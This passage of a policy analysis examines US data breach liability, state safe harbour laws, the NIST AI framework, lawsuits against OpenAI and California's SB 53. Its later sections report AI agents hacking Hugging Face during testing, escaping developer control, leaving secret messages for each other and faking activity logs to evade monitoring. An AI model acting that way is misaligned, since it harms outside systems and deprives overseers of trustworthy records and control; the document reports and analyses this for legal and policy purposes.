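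Data breach suits that get past the early stages usually settle, because a trial is risky for both sides. A company sued by thousands of people at once could lose an enormous sum, and the victims may struggle to prove that a particular breach led to a particular fraud, since thieves may have stolen the same Social Security number from several companies. Capital One agreed to pay $190 million to settle claims over a 2019 hack that exposed data on about 100 million Americans. Such payments give companies a reason to avoid breaches, but companies do not learn from a settlement which security controls a court would have considered sufficient.

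### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act without waiting for victims to sue. It has required companies to protect personal data under an old law against unfair and deceptive business practices, although that law does not mention computer security.

Hackers broke into the network of the hotel company Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009. They took card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC sued in 2012, alleging that Wyndham had stored card numbers as readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls. Wyndham replied that the agency had never told companies what security the law required.

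A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015. The law covers practices that cause substantial harm, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid it and the benefits do not outweigh it. The court thought a company could apply this test by comparing the likely harm with the cost of better security, much as in Hand's formula. The FTC had also published advice in 2007 that covered many of the same weaknesses.

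Wyndham settled that December and accepted a 20-year order that required annual outside assessments of its card security. If Wyndham passed an assessment against the payment card industry's standard, the FTC would treat it as meeting the order's main requirement. The agency thus made a private standard part of a government order against one company.

The FTC was less successful against LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file of information about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In 2018 another federal appeals court struck down the order as too vague to enforce, because it did not tell LabMD to do or stop doing anything specific. The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's poor security had been unfair under the law.

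A jury can decide after an accident whether a company was reasonable, but a company under an FTC order needs to know in advance what the order requires, because it can be fined for breaking it. The FTC responded to the LabMD ruling by making its orders more specific, with requirements such as encryption, access controls and yearly staff training. An order to "use" the NIST Cybersecurity Framework could be too vague in the same way as the LabMD order, since the framework lets each company choose its own targets.

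### Ohio's safe harbour law

*Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026) traces Ohio's safe harbour law to a 2012 data breach at the insurer Nationwide. Regulators and state attorneys general investigated for five years, and during the settlement talks nobody could say what "reasonable security" meant. Mike DeWine, then Ohio's attorney general, asked a group of specialists which practices companies should follow and how to get companies to adopt them. They proposed rewarding companies that followed a recognised standard, and the resulting law took effect in November 2018.

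The law, Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, gives companies a defence against claims that inadequate security led to a data breach. It covers torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence, but not breaches of contract. To use the defence, a company must prove that it created, maintained and complied with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to one of the standards the law names. These include:

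- the NIST Cybersecurity Framework
- NIST SP 800-171, the list of requirements for defence contractors, and NIST's larger catalogue of controls, SP 800-53
- the FedRAMP security assessment framework for cloud services
- the Center for Internet Security's controls
- the ISO 27000 family of security standards.

Companies covered by certain federal security rules, such as those for health records, can rely on those rules instead. A company that relies on the payment card standard must also follow another standard on the list. The law considers a company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data. When a standard changes, companies have a year to comply with the new version.

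In effect, Ohio made an exception to *The T.J. Hooper*. Without this defence, a jury could find a company careless even if it had followed a recognised standard, but a company that proves the defence wins. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* objects that this gives companies a way to avoid compensating victims and encourages them to lower their standards. Victims may lose less than that suggests, because even without the defence they could not win a negligence case against a company that had taken reasonable care. The defence therefore matters most when a standard requires less than a court would.

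Proving the defence could also be difficult. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that some of the named standards, including NIST's, have no standard process for certifying compliance. A court would have to decide how low a company could set its targets under the Cybersecurity Framework and still "reasonably conform". A company that chose SP 800-171 would face a clearer test but would have to meet more specific requirements.

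### Other states' laws

Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) lists nine states with laws that limit liability after a breach:

| State | In force | What a company must do | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 2010 | Follow the payment card standard if it accepts cards; otherwise encrypt personal data that leaves its secure systems | No damages, except for gross negligence or intentional misconduct |
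| Ohio | 2018 | Follow a written programme based on a named standard | Defence to tort claims |
| Utah | 2021 | Reasonably comply with such a programme | Defence to claims about security, and also about response and notification |
| Connecticut | 2021 | Follow such a programme | No punitive damages in tort cases, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Iowa | 2023 | Follow such a programme | Defence to tort claims |
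| Tennessee | 2024 | Avoid gross negligence and wilful misconduct | No liability in class actions |
| Texas | 2025 | Have fewer than 250 employees and a programme based on a recognised standard | No punitive damages |
| Nebraska | 2025 | Avoid gross negligence and wilful misconduct | No liability in class actions |
| Oklahoma | 2026 | Use "reasonable safeguards" and give notice of breaches | Defence to suits under the state's breach notification act, and no civil penalties |

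Other lists differ. National Law Review's *Incident Response Defenses* (2025), for example, includes Oregon.

Tennessee and Nebraska protect companies without requiring them to follow any standard, so their laws give companies no new reason to adopt one. Oklahoma's new law leaves courts to decide what "reasonable" means, which was the problem Ohio set out to solve. Oklahoma also passed a narrower law for hospitals in 2023, which names two sets of federal rules on health data.

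Utah's law offers broad protection, but a company loses that protection if it knew of a threat, failed to act in reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* calls Texas's law the weakest of the recent ones from a company's point of view. Curtiss doubts that Connecticut's law protects companies enough, since they get only six months to adapt to a revised standard and can still owe ordinary damages.

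Iowa also considers a company's security programme large enough if it costs at least as much as the expected loss from a breach, which is the possible damage multiplied by its probability. The hospital in the earlier example, with a 4% chance of a $5 million loss, would have to spend $200,000 a year. Hand's formula requires only the precautions that are worth their cost, which in the example meant spending $60,000 on encryption. Curtiss notes that Iowa's rule is circular, because better security lowers the probability of a breach and therefore the amount a company has to spend. A company could also choose optimistic figures, since good data on the risk is scarce.

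The governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed safe harbour bills in 2024, according to Troutman's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbors* (2024). Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that his state's bill would encourage companies to do the minimum to protect people's data.

Crowell & Moring note that the safe harbour laws that passed still leave companies open to government enforcement and claims for breach of contract. Under a 2021 federal law, health companies that have followed recognised security practices for at least a year can get lower fines and shorter audits from federal regulators after a breach.

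### Whether safe harbour laws have worked

No defendant is known to have won a case by using one of these defences. Curtiss wrote in January 2026 that courts had not tested Ohio's law, but relied on a 2022 news report, so a later ruling may have gone unnoticed. In that report, the law's co-sponsor, State Senator Bob Hackett, said he knew of no case that had tested it. Hackett thought the law might be discouraging people from suing, which would be hard to detect in court records.

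There is also no good evidence that the laws have improved security. The 2022 report said it was unclear how many companies were strengthening their security in response, and no published study seems to have compared breaches in states with and without these laws. Such a study would be difficult because many companies use the same computer systems to serve customers in every state. Companies that can prove the defence may also have had good security before the laws passed.

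The safe harbour defence is probably worth less to companies than it first appears. A judge can often dismiss a case at the start for lack of standing, but deciding whether a company complied with its security programme usually requires evidence. The company may therefore have to hand over documents and pay experts before it can win. Even so, a strong defence could help it negotiate a cheaper settlement.

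### Lawyers and breach investigations

To use a safe harbour, a company needs written records of its security, but after a breach, fear of lawsuits gives it a reason to write down as little as possible. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. They found that companies often let lawyers run breach investigations in the hope of keeping the findings out of court.

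Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. These protections may also cover the work of technical investigators hired by a lawyer. But in 2020 a court ordered Capital One to give the people suing it a report on its breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. A 2021 ruling against Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, made lawyers even less confident that they could keep such reports secret.

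Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 23 lawyers. None always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than 5% of the time, since it would have to list "all the screw ups". Lawyers who did want a report often edited it heavily, and one asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs".

Several lawyers particularly wanted to avoid written recommendations. If investigators recommend nine improvements and the company makes only three, victims of a later breach can use the list to show that the company knew what it should have done. But without the list, the company's staff may not know what to fix. One investigator pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses to block. Technical staff also lose a document they could use to ask managers for money. Lawyers were more willing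 to allow a report when the company's security had been good, so the worst failures were the least likely to be documented.

Lawyers also often refused to share written findings with insurers, regulators or the police, in case sharing them ended the legal protection. This helps explain the gaps in cyber insurers' claims files. Some lawyers preferred to hire investigators who had never worked for the company, because a court might be more likely to treat their work as legal advice. Those investigators then had to learn how the network was set up while responding to the attack.

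The interviews cannot show how common these practices are across all breaches, or how many later attacks they make possible. Many lawyers thought oral briefings were enough, and investigators may value written recommendations partly because they can bring the investigators more work. But some lawyers shared the investigators' concerns, and several said the Capital One ruling had changed their practice. One lawyer had obtained written reports in about three-quarters of cases before the ruling and went without them in at least three-quarters afterwards.

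Courts still order companies to disclose technical findings. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* describes a 2024 case against Samsung in which the court required the company to hand over investigators' slides and a technical report, but let it withhold a memo containing its lawyers' opinions.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping the records of a breach response confidential whether or not a lawyer is involved, while requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Victims would lose access to some candid internal documents but would get facts that companies now often avoid writing down. Investigators could also tell a company in writing what to fix without creating evidence for a lawsuit.

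## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework in state law and in court

Colorado and Texas have both passed laws that let a company cite NIST's AI RMF in its defence when the state accuses it of breaking the law, much as Ohio does with cybersecurity standards. Colorado repealed its version before it took effect, and the Texas version is narrower than it first appears. In lawsuits against AI developers, plaintiffs seem to have found the developers' own safety documents more useful than NIST's framework.

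### What the framework asks of a developer

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has two parts. The first explains how organisations can think about AI risk and lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system, such as being safe, secure, explainable and fair. The second contains four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which NIST divides into 72 subcategories. A company applies govern across the whole organisation and can apply the other three to a particular system.

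One subcategory, Measure 2.6, concerns safety. Suppose a frontier developer is about to release a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. A careful developer and one doing the minimum might carry out Measure 2.6 like this:

| What Measure 2.6 calls for | Careful developer | Developer doing the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Regular evaluation for the safety risks identified earlier | Outside specialists spend six weeks using the model to attack test networks | Staff run a public hacking benchmark in an afternoon |
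| Remaining risk within the organisation's risk tolerance | Sets a limit before testing and will not release a model that exceeds it | Sets a limit after seeing the results |
| Ability to fail safely | Has practised cutting off users and withdrawing the model | Has a written plan for withdrawing the model |
| Measures of monitoring and response times | Staff review alerts day and night and record how fast they respond | Software counts alerts, which staff read when they have time |

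Both developers could report that they had carried out Measure 2.6. An auditor might doubt that the second developer had shown its model to be safe, but NIST provides no test that would resolve the doubt. NIST also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, as the Cybersecurity Framework lets each company write its own target profile.

NIST says very little about catastrophic risk. It advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system where "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks. Developers made a similar promise in Seoul in 2024. But NIST does not define a catastrophic risk or explain how to test for one.

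In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. It lists 12 risks and suggests about 200 actions for managing them. The risks include hacking and the possibility that a model could help someone obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The profile is therefore closer to developers' own safety frameworks, but it sets no level of danger at which a developer should hold a model back.

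The deletions the White House requested in July 2025 would not make the framework more specific about catastrophic risk. NIST's website describes the revised version as "in progress" and gives no publication date.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 AI act aimed to stop discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required companies using these systems to run a risk management programme that followed the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework, according to Fryc. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* explains that such a programme would also help a company show it had taken reasonable care. Companies that followed a framework also had a defence against the state attorney general if they had found and fixed the violation themselves.

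Governor Jared Polis signed the act despite reservations about its complexity, and legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI challenged the act in federal court. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC (2026), reports that xAI based its case on the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that the Justice Department moved to join the case. The state attorney general then agreed with xAI to pause enforcement, and the court approved.

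On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement that had passed both houses by overwhelming majorities. It dropped the risk management programme, the duty of care and the defence for following a framework. Companies will instead have to tell people when an automated system plays a real part in an important decision about them. They will also have to explain unfavourable decisions and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider them. If a company breaks the law, it will usually get 60 days to fix the problem before the attorney general can act.

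The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI persuades the court to block it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. EPIC thought the changes might leave xAI with little or nothing to challenge.

Colorado's original act therefore never bound any company to the AI RMF, though some may have set up programmes in preparation. xAI mainly challenged the rules on discrimination, and the framework disappeared from the law along with them.

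Goodwin expects companies to keep using such frameworks anyway. The new law divides liability for discrimination between a system's developer and the company using it according to fault. Neither can shift its share to the other by contract, so each has a reason to keep evidence that it was careful. Goodwin's expectation is plausible, but the AI RMF is still as voluntary in Colorado as it was before 2024.

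### What the Texas defence requires

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of practices, such as building an AI system intending to incite people to harm themselves or to unlawfully discriminate against them. Only the state attorney general can enforce it. A violation that the company cannot fix carries a penalty of up to $200,000.

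Fryc describes the act as giving a defence to companies that comply with the AI RMF or another recognised framework. The wording of section 552.105(e) is narrower. A company can use this defence if it discovers its violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including red-teaming
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review process, if the company also "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

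Following the NIST profile is therefore not enough for the defence, because the company also has to discover the violation. A company that discovers it by red-teaming gets the defence without following any framework. Frontier developers already red-team their models, so the act gives them little reason to adopt the profile. The defence may also rarely matter, because a company that deliberately built a system to incite self-harm is unlikely to need an internal review to discover the violation.

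The defence applies only to cases brought by the attorney general. If parents sued a developer for negligence after a chatbot encouraged their child to self-harm, the developer could not use the defence. The developer could still offer its compliance with NIST's profile as evidence of reasonable care, as it could in a state with no AI law.

Because the Texas law refers to the latest version of the profile, NIST can change the conditions of the defence without a vote by the Texas legislature. Ohio's cybersecurity law gives companies a year to adapt when a standard changes, but the Texas section has no such period.

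Legislators in other states have proposed variations on both models. Some bills that Fryc reviewed would go further than Texas and protect developers from product liability suits. In return, developers would have to test and audit their systems and give the state attorney general information, including their red-team results.

### Whether courts already rely on the AI RMF

The decisions cited in Fryc's article do not support its further claim that courts are "already using" frameworks like the AI RMF to define the standard of care. Only one is an AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and the article cites it only as an example of people suing over chatbots as defective products. The others involve defendants such as a school district, a cruise line, carmakers and a tyre company, and the most recent dates from 2021, two years before NIST published the framework.

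Elsewhere in the article, Fryc claims more cautiously that courts "can" use the AI RMF this way. The older cases support this claim, since courts have long accepted voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care, but the stronger claim is better read as a prediction.

*Garcia* also shows why courts have had few chances to use the framework. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the core allegation is that the app's personalised content contributed to his decision. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to rule that its output was protected speech.

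When deciding whether to dismiss the case, the judge had to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims were true, so she did not have to decide how careful the company had been, with or without reference to a standard. That July she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, and in January 2026 they agreed to settle. Like most data breach suits, the case ended before a jury could consider what reasonable care required.

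In another case, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, not the courts, according to the Hawaii plaintiff's article in Scientific American, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. If courts accepted that argument, a voluntary standard could not become binding through litigation.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

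The Florida Attorney General (2026) sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The state blames ChatGPT for suicides, violence and addiction among teenagers, and brings ten claims, including negligence, defective design and deceptive business practices. In the negligence claim, it alleges that OpenAI failed to design a safe product, test it adequately or warn people of the risks, but names no standard that OpenAI should have met. The state never mentions NIST or ISO in the 83-page complaint, though it does rely on federal children's privacy rules, which are already binding.

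In October, eight more states each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of violating state consumer protection laws by misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

In a deception case under a consumer protection law, a state can compare what a company told the public with what it did, without first establishing how much testing a reasonable developer would do. The company's own statements therefore largely replace an outside standard.

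Some of the eight states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. That would be far more demanding than anything in the AI RMF. But experts do not agree on how to show alignment, so an order in those words could be too vague to enforce, as the FTC's order against LabMD was.

### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face hack

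The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed the computer-access suit on 29 September. The group argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

The nonprofit relies on a California law in force since January 2026 to argue that OpenAI cannot blame the agents' autonomy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The computer-access claim depends on whether OpenAI acted knowingly and without permission, so a court could decide it without considering whether OpenAI's testing met any safety standard.

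California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same hack on 16 November. The state alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it days later (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

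California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to contain them. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its testing, a claim that could cost the company $2,500 per violation. To rule on the nuisance claim, a court may have to decide which safeguards were adequate, and it could use published standards as evidence. NIST's framework would be of limited use because it does not specify how a developer should isolate a model during a hacking test.

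OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This is partly true, since Anthropic has said that its models breached three companies' systems, and Meta that one of its models hacked another company, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports. But in *The T.J. Hooper*, the court held the tug owners liable for lacking radios even though most of the industry also lacked them. A court could likewise find every major developer careless if they all test models without adequate containment.

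Hugging Face is well placed to bring a negligence case, since it could show that the attack harmed it directly. But its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue. That makes this incident less likely to produce a ruling on how carefully a developer must contain its models.

### When a company's safety documents become evidence against it

Florida's complaint shows how useful a developer's published safety details can be to its opponents. The state alleges that OpenAI cut testing of its GPT-4o model from months to a week to launch the model a day before a competing Google release. The complaint then cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it says requires extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by highly qualified specialists and outside auditors. Employees were reportedly dismayed to see the company treat its "vaunted new preparedness protocol" as an afterthought.

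OpenAI can reasonably answer that the requirements for high-risk systems did not apply because it had rated GPT-4o as a "medium" risk. The Preparedness Framework also concerned catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons, whereas Florida's case is mainly about conversations that allegedly led to suicide, violence or delusions. A company can follow its framework exactly and still be careless about a harm the framework does not cover.

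The state makes similar use of other OpenAI statements:

- OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of very capable AI. Florida alleges that the team received 1% to 2%.
- OpenAI wrote in a 2023 technical report that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes. Florida cites this as proof that the company knew of the danger.
- OpenAI later admitted that an update had made GPT-4o "overly supportive but disingenuous". Florida quotes the admission in its account of how the company put speed before safety.

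A vaguer promise about computing power would have been harder to disprove, and a less candid technical report would have given the state less evidence of what OpenAI knew. The lawyers who told breach investigators not to write reports were also worried about creating evidence that could be used against their clients.

Outsiders rely on these documents partly because they have little else. Stanciuc reports that, according to the state, OpenAI answered Bonta's September subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A court can order fuller disclosure later, but before that a plaintiff has to build a case from what the company publishes and what employees tell journalists.

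A safety promise can also help create a legal duty. Under a doctrine called negligent undertaking, someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly, for example if people relied on that protection. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes such a claim alongside design defect claims. If courts applied the doctrine to safety frameworks, a developer that promised to monitor its models for misuse could owe a duty to people who relied on that monitoring.

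Even an honest risk rating can expose a developer to accusations of breaking the law. In February 2026 Altman said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group then accused OpenAI of violating California's new AI safety law in how it released the model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The group would have had a weaker case if OpenAI had rated the model lower, so developers have a reason to set thresholds that their models are unlikely to reach.

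Lawsuits may push developers towards less informative standards. Suppose one developer promises six weeks of outside testing before every release and once cuts it to four, while a competitor promises "appropriate" testing and does one week. The first developer has been more careful but is easier to sue for deception, because it broke a specific promise. A company that claims only to be "aligned" with the AI RMF takes even less risk, since an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong.

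Other pressures work against this. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so they cannot avoid the risk by publishing nothing. A developer that has followed a detailed framework can also use it to show a jury that it was careful. Courts usually treat a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care, not as the legal standard, partly to avoid punishing companies that aim higher than the law requires.

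The competitor that promised almost nothing could also be liable for negligence. A court would ask whether one week of testing was reasonable given the danger, whatever the company had promised. The competitor's own documents would do little to answer that, so the plaintiff would need an outside standard. The plaintiff could use the AI RMF to show that a careful company evaluates its models for safety before release, but would need a more specific standard, or an expert witness, to show that one week was too short.

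## California's frontier AI law and the laws modelled on it

Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a large AI developer that breaks its own published safety framework also breaks state law. If a developer promised more than one week of testing but did only one, the state has to prove that it broke the promise, not that one week was too short. Senator Wiener's office says the bill he wrote "codifies" safety commitments that developers had already made voluntarily. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and no penalty under it has yet become public.

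### What the law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, in September 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach based on "trust but verify". SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, left out the yearly outside audits and the shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have required.

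The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that spent billions on training but sold almost nothing would be exempt from those duties, however dangerous its models were.

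A large developer must:

- write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks
- publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and state how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger
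- give its safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and not punish them for going to the authorities.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

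The framework has to address ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects model weights. It also has to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law names no particular standard, so a developer could apparently comply by writing that it had considered the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 and adopted neither. But if it states in its framework that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, SB 53 requires it to do so.

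### A promised test and an unpromised one

An analysis by the California Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Suppose developer A's framework promises that outside specialists will spend four weeks checking whether each new model could help someone build a biological weapon, while developer B's promises outside testing "where appropriate". If both release a model without outside testing, A has broken the law and B probably has not.

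The attorney general could prove the case against A by comparing A's framework with its testing records. Falsely claiming to have done the test would also be risky for A, because the law bans materially false statements about compliance.

But A, like a developer facing a deception suit, now has a reason to write its next framework like B's. A could also have avoided the breach by deleting the promise before the release, because the law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no test for whether the justification is good.

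KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. Anthropic loosened its pause commitment in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect. Even for a change to a document with legal force, the law would only have required Anthropic to publish the change and explain it.

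### The size of the penalty

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in under eight minutes. If skipping a four-week test raised its revenue by 1% during those weeks, the company would take in about $52 million more.

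SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the penalty for later violations at 30%, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the first penalty could have reached $100 million.

The $1 million cap applies only to the state's penalty under SB 53. Victims can still sue for damages, and a proven breach could help them show that a company had misled the public or been careless. For a large developer, the risk of such lawsuits probably matters more than the penalty.

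### What happened to the frameworks

Most large developers were already publishing frameworks. The legislature acknowledged this in the law, but found that some developers were not reporting consistently or in enough detail.

OpenAI's experience shows that the law can add to a company's framework but is hard to enforce. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, explain that OpenAI promises in this framework to assess every new model for four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI is to place the model in one of three tiers for each risk, and the tier determines the safeguards. The company's older Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, according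 to the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing tiers for any of them. The Midas Project, which also made the February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex that Fortune reported, alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times. OpenAI says it is confident it has complied. It did publish evaluations of these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for hacking.

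The complaint looks strongest on loss of control. OpenAI may have left required results out of its published reports if it assigned tiers and kept them private, or broken its own framework if it never assigned them. OpenAI could argue that its other evaluations served the same purpose, but that argument is difficult to make for a danger the other framework does not assess. The Midas Project cannot take the question to court itself, because only the attorney general can.

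Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's thresholds affected its work. In August, weeks after disclosing that its models had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the critical level and that the company had paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls (Fortune (2026)). But OpenAI had other reasons to pause, having just lost control of its agents, so the law may have made little difference.

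### The hack that OpenAI did not have to report

The Hugging Face hack was the first major test of the law's incident reporting. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes a news report that the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

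The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

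No deaths or injuries were reported from the hack, and there is no sign that it caused $1 billion of damage, which rules out the first three. Deception is less clear. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability.

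In late August, after the hearing, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. That sounds like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. The state could still conclude that the deception did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but its answer in August did not settle that question.

Most of what the public knows about the hack comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the investigators OpenAI chose to let in. Those investigators could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the similar break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models either.

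The public cannot tell whether any developer has filed an incident report. Developers submit these reports confidentially through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The first anonymised summary is due in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

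### Whistleblowers and the attorney general

Employees could reveal that a developer had skipped a test, even when no outsider would notice. But SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed this group.

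SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably not cover an engineer who trains models and learns of a skipped test. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, but perhaps not for reporting a serious danger that didn't involve breaking the law. Unlike the False Claims Act, SB 53 offers no reward for reporting, though an employee who wins a retaliation case under SB 53 can recover legal fees.

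So far, state officials seem to have relied more on older laws. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent on 4 August, several state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and said it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. California's suit over the hack, filed in November, also seems to rely mainly on nuisance and deception claims, which do not depend on what OpenAI put in its framework.

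### California's attempt to add outside checks

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The following month Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, neither of which requires a developer to have an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 creates a system of state-approved verifiers that developers may choose to hire. If someone sues the developer, a court can consider the audit but does not have to treat it as decisive. The state has until May 2027 to set the criteria for approving verifiers. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029.

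Newsom then issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on 18 September. The order told state agencies to speed up work on the auditing laws and to recommend, by 16 November, whether to require independent verification, place auditors inside companies, require shutdown mechanisms and widen incident reporting. Most of these changes would need new legislation. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators voted to bring it in sooner.

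### New York, Illinois and Congress

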